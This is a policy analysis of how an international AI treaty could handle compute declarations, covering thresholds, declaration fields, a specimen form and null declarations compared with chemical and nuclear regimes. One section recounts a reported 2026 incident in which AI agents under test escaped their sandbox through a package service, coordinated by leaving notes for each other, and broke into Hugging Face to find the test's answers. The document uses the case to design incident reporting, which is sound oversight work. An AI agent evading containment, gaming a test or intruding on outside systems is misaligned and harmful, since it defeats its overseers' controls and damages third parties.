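States could at least make the trigger easy to change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of six to 24 months, so the procedure seems to need to be faster than the chemical treaty's. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the size of a declarable cluster immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approves it. If the size were suddenly lowered, a company that had lawfully bought 15 chips the week before could have to declare them, and the rules would need to give it time to file.

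Scher and colleagues also consider introducing the duty in stages. States would declare and centralise sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could begin with the sites that are easiest to find, but a dishonest state would have extra weeks to break up its smaller clusters and hide the chips.

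A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents makes sense for a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For an agreement that only collects declarations, a threshold of around 1,000 is easier to defend. A site just below that size would need nearly ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The higher threshold would also exempt most university departments. It would need regular review, because a threefold improvement in training methods would cut the ten months to a little over three.

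### Laboratories with few chips

A laboratory with two eight-chip servers would not appear on Scher and colleagues' register, but a training run there could pass 10²² FLOP in a week or two. The laboratory would then have to report the run, and inspectors from the United States and China would have to travel to a building that the state had never needed to declare. The technical body would therefore learn of such a laboratory only if the laboratory trained above that limit and reported the run honestly.

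For such groups, the draft relies on watching people. Each state would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers whose work is close to the restricted subjects. The technical body could arrange interviews, monitor where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. States would also have to make research that the draft calls "controlled" available for review. This amounts to a declaration of research, but the draft does not specify what the declaration should contain.

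Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A register of organisations could plausibly cover the 5,000 staff, but hardly the millions with basic knowledge. It could ask each organisation for its address, research fields, number of staff and sources of rented computing. The draft has no such register. Adding one would take little effort, but it would still miss a small group working on a new approach with ordinary hardware, a case Scher and colleagues admit is hard to detect.

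### Rented computers

Scher and colleagues' register would include a cloud company's chips without naming the tenants who use them. The duty to report training runs partly makes up for this, because it applies to whoever conducts the run, but it would also affect many ordinary customers. A tenant running 500 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed passes 10²² FLOP in 14 hours, so an overnight job would need written approval from the inspectors of two foreign powers, or of one if the site were in the United States or China.

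The draft is less clear about which government must report when the tenant is abroad. It makes each state report training runs by any "entity within its jurisdiction". If a Norwegian company trains a model on rented chips in Texas, Norway appears to have to report it, although the chips and the inspectors are in the United States. If the company came from a country outside the agreement, the text would not clearly require anyone to report. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring at the data centre to catch forbidden training by such customers, and mention a ban on renting to them as a stricter alternative.

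A tenant can also divide its work among several cloud companies. Suppose it trains a model with 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at one company and then continues with the same amount at another. Each company sees a job below the reporting limit, and only the tenant knows that the total is 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The tenant therefore has to declare the total, and each cloud company should have to declare its own part so that somebody can check the total against those parts.

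### Military sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would not be exempt from the register. Scher and colleagues' definition of a declarable cluster includes "every supercomputer", so it would presumably cover machines that simulate nuclear explosions and have nothing to do with AI. The draft does allow for different checks at sensitive sites, which could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who do enter.

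Scher and colleagues note that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. They think lighter checks would make the agreement easier to accept, but acknowledge that it could suffer if it looked unfair. Still, reducing access is a better compromise than leaving the sites off the register. The nuclear agreements let a state withdraw fuel for submarines, but the state must still report how much it has withdrawn. The operators of a military data centre could likewise report its location and chip count while still arguing with the technical body about cameras. If the agreement exempted military sites altogether, a government could avoid reporting its largest cluster by moving it to an air base.

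## What should a declaration say about purpose, nature, operating period and effects?

Scher and colleagues' draft register would list a site's chips, but inspectors would have to find out who uses them and why. Entries on purpose, nature, operating period and effects could save inspectors some of that work, but an operator could fill in several of them truthfully without giving inspectors any useful information.

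### Purpose

An inspector needs to know whether a site trains models, runs them for users or does some other kind of computing. A statement of intentions would hardly help, because an operator could defend an answer like "developing safe and useful AI" whatever the site was used for.

Even a specific and honest answer can go out of date within months. Elon Musk's company built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, mainly for its own model, Grok, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. In 2026 it leased the whole site to a rival, Anthropic, which wanted the 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts mainly to serve paying users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. A declaration made in January would still have had the right address, chips and power supply in June, but the wrong tenant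 and purpose.

A lease of that size is easy to trace. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month. Changes within one company are harder to trace. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra to more secure computers. Within a week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to reinforcement learning for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. Electricity readings alone would probably have shown very little of this change.

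Percentages in fixed categories are a better way to declare what a facility is used for than free text, because a percentage is specific enough to be shown to be false. The natural unit is the chip-hour, meaning one chip available for one hour, since operators' scheduling software records which job ran on which chips and cloud companies charge customers on much the same basis. Five categories would cover most sites: training, the developer's own research using finished models, serving outside users, other computing, and idle time.

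Two of these need careful definitions. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before the developer uses the results to adjust its parameters. The attempts are inference, so an operator could count most of the job as inference and report only a small share as training. The agreement should count all computing that contributes to changing a model's parameters as training. It should also separate computing for research agents from computing for paying customers, although the chips do similar work for both. Invoices would help distinguish the two, since outside users generally pay.

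Percentages can also hide a large training run. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed can complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, or 8 per cent of a year. The operator could truthfully report 92 per cent inference after training a model large enough to fall under California's law. The entry therefore needs to list the largest training runs, with the FLOP used in each, alongside the percentages.

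Baker and colleagues describe a way to check such figures, which they call compute accounting. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared jobs on a secure cluster to see whether they give the claimed results. They would then add up the computing in all the declared jobs and compare the total with an estimate from power meters or other sensors. The method still needs research, and small errors matter at large sites. A 5 per cent error in a year's estimate for 100,000 H100s would be 44 million chip-hours, enough for a run of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is six times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

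Until the method is ready, inspectors would have to check the percentages against job logs, contracts, invoices and staff interviews. This would catch an operator who declared a training centre as a weather service, but it might miss one who moved 5 per cent from one column to another.

The declaration should have only one free-text field, where the operator must describe "other computing" if it exceeds, say, 5 per cent of chip-hours. The field is needed because operators will do kinds of work that the drafters did not foresee.

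### Nature

An inspector should be able to learn from the entry on nature whom to ask and what equipment to expect. The operator can give inspectors access to the building and the job logs, but it may know little about a customer's work, so the declaration should also name large tenants. A tenant that resells its capacity should have to name the companies that use it. The declaration should name the owner of the chips too, because the owner's purchase records may show more chips than the operator has declared.

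As well as total capacity, the operator should list its chips by type and describe the network within each hall, between halls and to other sites. Colossus 1 contains different types of chip, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this mixture may be a main reason for leasing it out. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, also reports delays in the links between Colossus 1 and the company's other data centres. A single figure in H100-equivalents would have made the site look better suited to a large training run than it was.

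An inspector can count racks and trace cables to check these answers, though an operator can change the cables after she leaves. Links to other sites may matter more in future. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a declaration that covers only one building's network will miss part of the cluster.

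The share of research done by AI agents is much harder to define. Governments might want this figure because agents that do more of the research could speed up development of the next model. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that the evidence on such automation comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. This supports making the entry compulsory, but the companies' own figures for 2026 show that the answer would depend heavily on how the entry is worded.

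Anthropic rated its research and development on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure exceeds 90 per cent if it includes AL3, at which the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May.

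OpenAI measured time instead. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, so agents supplied about 76 per cent of the combined hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

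If a form required only the "share of research done by AI", Anthropic could truthfully enter 26, 80 or 90 per cent, and OpenAI could truthfully enter 76. Anthropic's scale comes closest to what a government would want to know, but someone has to judge who was leading each task, and Anthropic based those judgements on Slack messages and other internal records.

Self-assessments of this kind need outside checks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the research section of an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey. After later receiving access to internal data and interviewing researchers, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating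 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. An annual form is unlikely to produce a more precise estimate than months of privileged access did.

People also disagree about whether such reports should be compulsory. OpenAI says governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say companies should publish information on automation voluntarily, and that the law should require publication only for risk management. Their position applies less to a confidential declaration, which need not reveal anything to competitors.

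*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests measures that an outsider could audit more easily, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital and how researchers divide their time. These measures describe a whole company, and the agents on one project may run in several buildings. For a single site, the best entry is the number of chip-hours that AI agents used for the developer's own research. Any rating of how far AI leads the research belongs in a separate report from the developer.

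### Operating period

An inspector needs dates to work out how much computing a site could have done. Suppose an operator installs 25,000 chips at the start of each quarter. The site ends the year with 100,000 chips, but had only 63 per cent of the chip-hours it would have had if all of them had been there since January. An inspector who knew only the final number would overestimate how much computing the site could have done, and would try to account for computing that never took place. The operator should therefore give a date for each large addition or removal of chips, as well as for the start of construction, first use and closure.

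States can check some of these dates from outside. Satellite photographs show roughly when construction began, and Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to track each other's investments in computing and power in broad terms without cooperation. The electricity supplier's records are more precise.

"First use" needs a definition because operators test new chips for weeks before opening a site, and a real training run can serve as the test. The safest rule is to count the first job above a set size, even if it is a test. Closure also needs a definition, since an operator could restart a hall of switched-off chips in days. The operator should have to keep filing declarations until the chips have gone to another declared site or inspectors have confirmed their destruction.

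For planned runs, the operator or tenant should give the starting month, the number of chips, the expected length and the total FLOP. Plans will often slip, sometimes for good reasons. After agents under test broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A rule that punished delays would discourage such pauses. A developer should be free to start late or train less and explain afterwards, but should have to give notice before starting early or using, say, a fifth more FLOP than planned.

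Changes of use need a similar allowance. An operator might have 14 days to report a new tenant with more than a tenth of the chips, or a shift of more than 20 percentage points between categories over a month. This rule would have covered the Colossus 1 lease but not OpenAI's switch from Astra to other models, which stayed within the training category. If an agreement placed special controls on certain models, declarations would need a separate entry for the chips working on them.

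The drafters must also decide how far back the first declaration should go. The declaration forms for chemical and biological weapons go back to 1946, but old data centres matter less than old weapons factories. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in training methods. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP three years ago would take about 4 × 10²⁴ today. Declaring sites and training runs from the past three years would probably be enough.

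A copy of a model does not wear out, so the developer should list every model above a set size that it still holds, however old, and give a digital fingerprint of each (a short code calculated from the model's file). Otherwise a developer could train a forbidden model after the agreement took effect and claim to have had it for years.

Past runs will be hard to check in detail because developers may not have kept the data that inspectors would need to rerun them. Inspectors would still have purchase records, electricity bills and employees' recollections. Developers would have less reason to lie if the agreement did not penalise them for runs that were legal at the time.

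### Effects

The best reason for including effects is that two sites can have the same chips, tenants and hours while one produces a chatbot for schools and the other a model that can break into computer networks. The list of models must include those that developers keep for themselves. thezvi quotes the researcher Peter Wildeford as observing that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only when one includes companies' unreleased models. An inspector with a list of only released models would see older and less capable models than the developer's own staff use.

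The objections to an effects entry are serious. Before a model is trained, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, and experts can disagree afterwards about whether a test result shows a real danger. The developer normally chooses the tests and judges the results itself, so it can get a reassuring result by testing lazily, for example with too little time or without useful tools.

A reasonable compromise is to require estimates before a large run and results after it. The estimate would include the planned FLOP, the tests the developer will carry out, and the score on each test that would call for extra safeguards. The developer would report the scores within 30 days of finishing the run, or before using the model heavily internally if that came sooner. Because the developer would have named the tests in advance, it could not later pick the ones that made the model look safest.

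A forecast of the scores themselves would be less useful, because a developer could give a range so wide that any result would fit. But if a model scored far above an honest forecast, the inspector would have reason to ask what had changed in the training method.

An independent evaluator should repeat a sample of the tests. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees. Such evaluators could check declared results without moving the model to another building.

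The share of computing used for safety work would be a poor addition to this entry. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research computing for safety, but the company cautioned, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, that safety research can take a great deal of time without much computing. Companies could also raise the figure by relabelling projects.

Electricity use is the most reliable effect to declare, because a supplier with no stake in the AI work measures it. It also matters to neighbours who share the grid, and inspectors can use the figure to check the entries on chips and purpose.

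### Testing an incident entry on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents were supposed to have no internet access. They reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model the company never intended to release was mainly responsible.

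The first sign came two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory during a training run. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the company opened a security incident the next day. It rebuilt the service by 8 July, but agents regained internet access that same day. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to the break-in a day later.

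An incident entry would have helped only if the right event had triggered it. The table assumes the 72-hour reporting deadline in New York's law and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that Fist and colleagues describe.

| Event that triggers a report | When OpenAI staff knew | Report due | Compared with 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gets forbidden internet access | Late May | Around the end of May | About six weeks before |
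| The company opens a security incident | 5 July | 8 July | Three days before |
| Agents break into another company | 20 July | 23 July | Twelve days after |

If harm to outsiders were the trigger, the report would have been due two days after OpenAI had already told the public. A report on 8 July would probably have described a fault that the company thought it had fixed. A report of the sighting in late May would have been much more useful, because an inspector could have asked which other tests relied on Artifactory and whether the agents could reach the internet through it again.

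That still depends on employees sharing what they see within the company. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. A legal duty would give employees who saw such behaviour a reason to report it, but they would have to recognise it as reportable.

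The trigger can't be too sensitive, either. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. If every block counted as an incident, Anthropic alone would have filed over 21,000 reports that month. Its staff also receive about 50 high-priority cases a week from a separate system, or 2,600 a year, and even that would be too many for a small inspectorate to handle. A better trigger would be a confirmed case of an agent getting into a network, account or computer that its operator meant to keep closed to it.

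First reports will contain mistakes. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and referred to "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release, and disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The full technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. An agreement should therefore require a short report within 72 hours, corrections as the facts emerge and a final account within perhaps 60 days, and it should not penalise honest corrections.

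Reports from victims are a useful check. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked for some login credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. An inspector who had received a report about escaped agents in May might have connected it to Hugging Face's disclosure sooner.

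Outside reviewers also need to be free to choose which dates they examine. METR and the research group Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the break-in, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the sighting in May and the discovery on 19 July.

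An inspector would also need to know where the agents were running, but none of the 16 entries in OpenAI's published timeline identifies a building. The developer should file the incident report, since it understands the test, and list each declared site involved by its number.

### A specimen declaration

Suppose an agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers a site with 100,000 H100s. The site is fictional, as are its operator, Ridgeway Compute, and its main tenant, a developer called Larkin AI. The table shows the site's record at the end of January 2028, after its first annual report. It deliberately includes some entries that a committee might ask for but an inspector might not need.

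| Field | Specimen entry | When required |
|---|---|---|
| Site number and location | No. 147; address, coordinates and plan of four halls | Start; on change |
| Stated aim | "Advancing AI for science and industry" | Start |
| Operator | Ridgeway Compute | Start; on change |
| Owners | Building: a property fund. Chips: Ridgeway Compute | Start; on change |
| Tenants | Larkin AI, 70,000 chips; national weather service, 6,000; smaller customers, 24,000 | Start; on change |
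| Chips | 100,000 H100s | Start; on change |
| Network | All four halls can work on one job; no fast link to another site | Start; on change |
| Floor area and water | 45,000 square metres; 600,000 cubic metres a year | Annually |
| Dates | Construction from March 2025; 40,000 chips from 1 February 2026; 100,000 from 1 October 2026 | Start; on change |
| Past large runs | 30,000 chips, April to July 2026, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Start |
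| Older models held | Larkin 3, with fingerprint | Start |
| Use of chip-hours | Large training run, 16%; other training and experiments, 20%; research by agents, 12%; outside users, 36%; weather forecasting, 6%; idle, 10% | Annually; on large change |
| Research led by AI | 30% | Annually |
| Planned run | 60,000 chips for 90 days from May 2027; 1.85 × 10²⁶ FLOP | On change, 30 days before the run |
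| Planned tests | Hacking, biological weapons, autonomous research; a limit for each | On change, with the plan |
| Expected effect on society | "Strongly positive" | On change, with the plan |
| Completed run | 60,000 chips for 100 days; 2.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP | On change, within 30 days of the end |
| New models and results | Larkin 4, unreleased; above the limit for hacking, below the others | On change, within 30 days of the end |
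| Computing spent on safety | 7% | Annually |
| Incidents | 12 June 2027: agents under test reached the internet; report corrected 2 July | On change, within 72 hours |
| Electricity | 985 gigawatt-hours | Annually |

Ridgeway would fill in the entries on the building, chips, tenants and electricity, and Larkin would fill in those on its training runs, models and incidents. The site number would link the two sets of entries.

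### Which entries would an inspector use?

One way to test an entry is to change the answer and see whether the inspector would do anything differently. If Ridgeway had declared 80,000 chips instead of 100,000, the inspector would expect fewer racks and a smaller electricity bill. If Larkin had moved out, she would need to interview somebody else. If the network had connected the site to another campus, she would have to visit both before deciding how large a model Larkin could train.

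The entries on chip-hours and electricity are most useful together, because each can be checked against the other. The site had 876 million chip-hours available in 2027, and Ridgeway says 90 per cent of them, or 788 million, were used. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that comes to 985 gigawatt-hours, which matches the meter reading. Real figures would not match so closely, because idle chips draw some power and busy ones do not always draw the maximum.

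Suppose the meter had shown 1,090 gigawatt-hours instead. That is almost what the site would use if every chip worked all year, so the inspector would doubt that a tenth of the chip-hours were idle. Those 88 million chip-hours would be enough for a second run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She would ask for the job logs of the supposedly idle chips and interview the night staff.

The dates would help her check Larkin's claim about the past run. Larkin says it used 30,000 chips from April to July 2026, which is possible because Ridgeway had 40,000 installed then. If Larkin had claimed 60,000, one of the two companies would be wrong. The 2027 run used about 11 per cent more FLOP than planned because it lasted ten days longer. That is within the 20 per cent allowance, and a short explanation should be enough.

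Larkin 4's hacking score would change the inspection more than anything else on the form. The inspector would want to know who can use the model, how well Larkin has isolated it and whether someone could steal a copy. Those questions are more urgent because agents had already escaped once, in June. If the planned tests had not included hacking, she would have had to request a hacking test to learn how capable the model was.

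Five entries fail the test. The stated aim and the expected effect on society would read the same for almost any company, so the inspector would ignore them. Floor area and water use may interest planning and environmental officials, but the inspector can learn more about computing from the chip count and the electricity meter. The figure for safety computing would not change which rooms she visits or what she asks.

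The fifth item the declaration can omit is the 30 per cent of research led by AI. That figure belongs in a report on the company, because a sharp rise might persuade an agency to visit Larkin more often. An inspector would learn little about this building from it, but she could check the logs for the 12 per cent of chip-hours used by research agents. The declaration can also omit the building's owner, unless the owner controls access to the site, because Ridgeway owns the chips and has the purchase records.

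## Should those with nothing to declare have to say so?

An inspector could learn a good deal about site 147 from Ridgeway's declaration, but couldn't tell whether a country that sent in no forms had no large computing sites or was hiding one. An agreement can partly solve this problem by requiring those with nothing to declare to file a null declaration, or null for short. Drafters could mean any of four duties by this requirement.

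| Duty | Who files | What the filer signs |
|---|---|---|
| First null | Every state without a declarable site, once, on joining | "We looked and found none" |
| Recurring null | The same states, every year | "We still have none" |
| No-change return | Anyone who has filed before | "Our last declaration is still right" |
| Company null | Companies, to their own government | "We have no declarable site or training run" |

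A no-change return can replace a recurring null declaration only if the state's last declaration was null. A state that declared three data centres last year and has changed nothing since can file a no-change return, but it can't say it has nothing to declare. Null declarations from companies matter because a treaty binds states, and a government usually has to ask companies what is in their data centres.

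### What silence can mean

A government that submits no declaration may have nothing to declare. It may also be hiding a site, or it may never have checked, because no official has had a reason to find out how many AI chips the country's companies and universities own.

A state that has not filed a declaration may just be late. Kuwait had chemical activities to declare for 2024, but its declaration is dated 30 March 2026, one day short of a year after the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Anyone who checked the filings during that year would have found no declaration from Kuwait, just as they would have found none from a country with no chemical industry.

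Requiring a government to declare that it has no declarable sites gives it a reason to look for them, because the official who signs the declaration needs some grounds for it. Britain's authority for the chemical treaty contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect the information it needs, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Britain has plenty to declare, but a government that expected to find nothing would still have to make a smaller search of the same kind. For AI, it could ask the grid operator which sites draw more than a megawatt, and then ask the owners what they run there.

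The signature also gives inspectors a person to question. If nobody has signed, an enquiry about an undeclared building can be passed between ministries for months, with each saying that another was responsible.

A government that hides a declarable site breaks the treaty whether or not it files a null declaration. But if it has to sign one, it can no longer excuse its silence by saying that it misread the rules or missed the deadline. If the declaration is false, the government either searched badly or lied, and an inspector can try to find out which by asking for evidence of the search.

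An inspector can check a nil declaration only if it describes the search behind it. An official who has never looked for facilities can sign "no declarable facilities" as easily as one who has. Suppose the threshold for declaring a facility is 1,000 H100-equivalents. A small country's energy ministry files a nil declaration explaining that the grid operator listed nine sites drawing more than a megawatt, that the ministry asked all nine for chip counts, and that the largest, a university computing centre, has 640 H100-equivalents. An inspector can check that number and ask again if exporters report sending another 2,000 chips to the country.

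### Chemical nulls: compulsory once, then voluntary

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members with nothing to declare to say so when they join, but not repeatedly. Article III makes each new member declare whether it has chemical weapons, so a member without any has to answer no. The OPCW legal adviser's 2002 checklist includes "initial declarations (including nil declarations)" among the tasks for a member's first 30 days. Tanzman and Kellman point out that a member with no weapons, no weapons factories and no chemical industry may never have to declare anything again.

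The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) notes in a footnote that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require members to submit annual declarations when they have nothing to declare, but that a number of them do so voluntarily.

At the end of both 2023 and 2024, Tonga was the only member that had not filed its initial declaration on industry. Annual declarations are much less complete. By the end of March 2026, 90 of the convention's 193 members had declared activities for 2024, 11 had filed null declarations, which state that there were none to declare, and 92 had filed nothing for that year. Only about one in nine of the 103 members that did not declare activities had therefore stated that they had none.

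The number of null declarations that arrive on time has hardly changed. The OPCW (2024) counted seven for 2022, and its later reports list eight for 2023, seven for 2024 and six for 2025.

Compulsion probably explains only part of the difference. A first null declaration is a one-time task, and the OPCW's staff can keep reminding a government for years until it submits one. An annual null declaration is due again soon after those reminders succeed.

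Voluntary null declarations also leave gaps that nobody can interpret. Afghanistan, Mongolia and Tajikistan filed null declarations for 2023. By the end of March 2026 all three had sent nothing for 2024, although Mongolia had filed one for 2025. None of them had to file, so the OPCW's staff have no grounds for treating a missing declaration as a warning.

A missing declaration is more informative when the state has declared something before. Eight members had activities to declare for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023, and the OPCW asked each of them whether those activities were still declarable. If members had to file every year even with nothing to declare, a state whose last declarable plant had closed would have had to say so, and the staff could have treated all eight forms as overdue. The OPCW could identify these eight only because they had declared earlier, so a state that had concealed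 a plant from the start would not have been on the list.

For the bottom tier of ordinary chemical plants, the OPCW checklist calls for an update only if a plant's status changes. A year without an update could therefore mean either that no plant's status changed or that nobody checked.

A state can also file a null for a single category. For 2024, Britain declared activities under several headings and entered a null for Schedule 3 plant sites. The same practice would improve an AI declaration. If Ridgeway left the incidents box empty, an inspector would not know whether there had been no incidents or nobody had filled in the box. Writing "none" takes a few seconds, so every declared site should have to do so wherever it has nothing to report.

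### How small quantities protocols suspended reporting

For three decades the IAEA excused states with little nuclear material from most of their reporting, but in 2005 its board decided that this was a weakness. A state with little or no nuclear material, and none in a nuclear facility, could add a "small quantities protocol" to its safeguards agreement. The agency published a standard text for these protocols in 1974. The protocol suspended most of the agreement's detailed procedures as long as the state met the conditions, according to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006). The state still had to keep its nuclear material out of weapons.

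The conditions used limits from the agency's 1972 model agreement, as an IAEA background text published by the Acronym Institute explains. The limits include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

A state that kept eight tonnes of natural uranium in a warehouse did not have to report it. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA could not require an initial report from such a state or verify one. If the state began to build a reactor, it did not have to tell anyone until six months before bringing in nuclear material. Eight tonnes of natural uranium contains about 57 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kg, once enriched, as roughly enough for a bomb.

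The protocol's flaw was that it was meant for states with little material but suspended the report that would have shown how much they had. The agency therefore had no routine way to tell whether a state had eight tonnes or eighty.

The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, described these limitations in a report to the board of governors in May 2005. He proposed that the board either stop approving protocols and ask states to give up the ones they had, or rewrite the standard text. In June the board agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system. At a seminar on the practical implications in early September, the IAEA answered states' technical, legal and financial questions.

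On 20 September 2005 the board chose to keep the protocol but rewrite it. A state with an existing or planned facility could no longer have the protocol. Any other state could, but it had to send an initial report on its nuclear material, report any new facility as soon as it decided to build one, and accept inspections. Small states could therefore no longer report nothing, though they could combine several routine reports into one a year.

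The decision did not immediately change the protocols that 76 states already had in force, according to UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material*. The board said it would approve only the new text from then on. But each existing protocol was an agreement between the agency and one state, so the agency needed that state's consent to replace it.

An AI treaty that exempted states "without significant computing capacity" would repeat the mistake, because inspectors would have only a government's word that its state qualified. The mistake would also be hard to correct if states could refuse a revised rule. Six months' notice would be even less useful for a data centre than for a reactor, since an operator with a finished building and a power supply could install thousands of chips in less time.

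### Nothing to declare, or nothing new

The Additional Protocol requires states with no changes to report to say so in their annual update. States can also enter "nothing to declare" under individual headings. A country with a research reactor and no centrifuge industry would describe the reactor site and enter "nothing to declare" under centrifuge parts. If inspectors later found a workshop making rotor tubes, the government could hardly claim to have overlooked the heading.

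Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have a cover sheet for the same purpose. On it, a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form in the annual exchange. If it ticks the second box, it gives the year of its last declaration so readers know which form to look up. If a government did this for ten years, readers would be relying on a ten-year-old description of a laboratory.

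Participation in this voluntary exchange has grown. States sent 17 reports in 1987, 105 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization* (2025). The 2024 total is about 60 per cent of the membership.

Participation in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, by contrast, has fallen. The General Assembly calls on states to report their exports and imports of tanks, warships, missiles and other major weapons to the Register each year, and a state that has traded none can send a "nil return". In 2000, experts appointed by governments recommended a simpler form for these returns. A later group (United Nations, 2016) expressed serious concern that reporting had declined since 2008, and found that nil returns had declined too. It proposed a rolling nil return, valid for up to three years, for states with no plans to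 buy such weapons.

Participation was still low years later. According to the United Nations (2024), 37 per cent of its members had reported to the Register, although 170 had done so at least once by 2016. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) Secretariat recorded between 72 and 79 reports for each year from 2022 to 2025.

Yet the 2016 group estimated that the Register covered about 90 per cent of the world's international transfers of conventional arms, probably because relatively few countries export most of the weapons, and those countries report. If an exporter reports selling 40 tanks to a country, it matters less whether the buyer reports them too. The market for advanced AI chips has even fewer large suppliers, so their reports could fill many of the gaps left by states that don't report.

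The Arms Trade Treaty obliges members to report their trade every year, but Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, found that only 68 per cent had filed a report for 2024 by the time it began its analysis. A compulsory deadline therefore does not ensure that all members report on time.

| Report | Compulsory? | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, initial declaration | Yes | Every member except Tonga |
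| Chemical, annual null | No | 11 for 2024, with 92 members silent |
| Biological, annual forms | No | 113 in 2024, about 60 per cent of members |
| UN Register, annual return | No | 37 per cent of UN members |
| Arms Trade Treaty, annual report | Yes | 68 per cent of members for 2024 |

### The American no-activity statement

The reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 included a null declaration for companies, called an "affirmation of no applicable activities". AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) says that covered persons would file it if they had nothing to report. Since the rule covered every US citizen and company, that could suggest that even companies that do no AI work, such as bakeries, would have had to file one every three months.

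Under the rule BIS proposed, only companies that had already notified the Commerce Department of a large training run or cluster would have had to say when they had nothing to declare, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule's introduction in the Federal Register likewise limits the duty to companies that had filed at least one report. A company that had never reached the thresholds would therefore not have had to say so.

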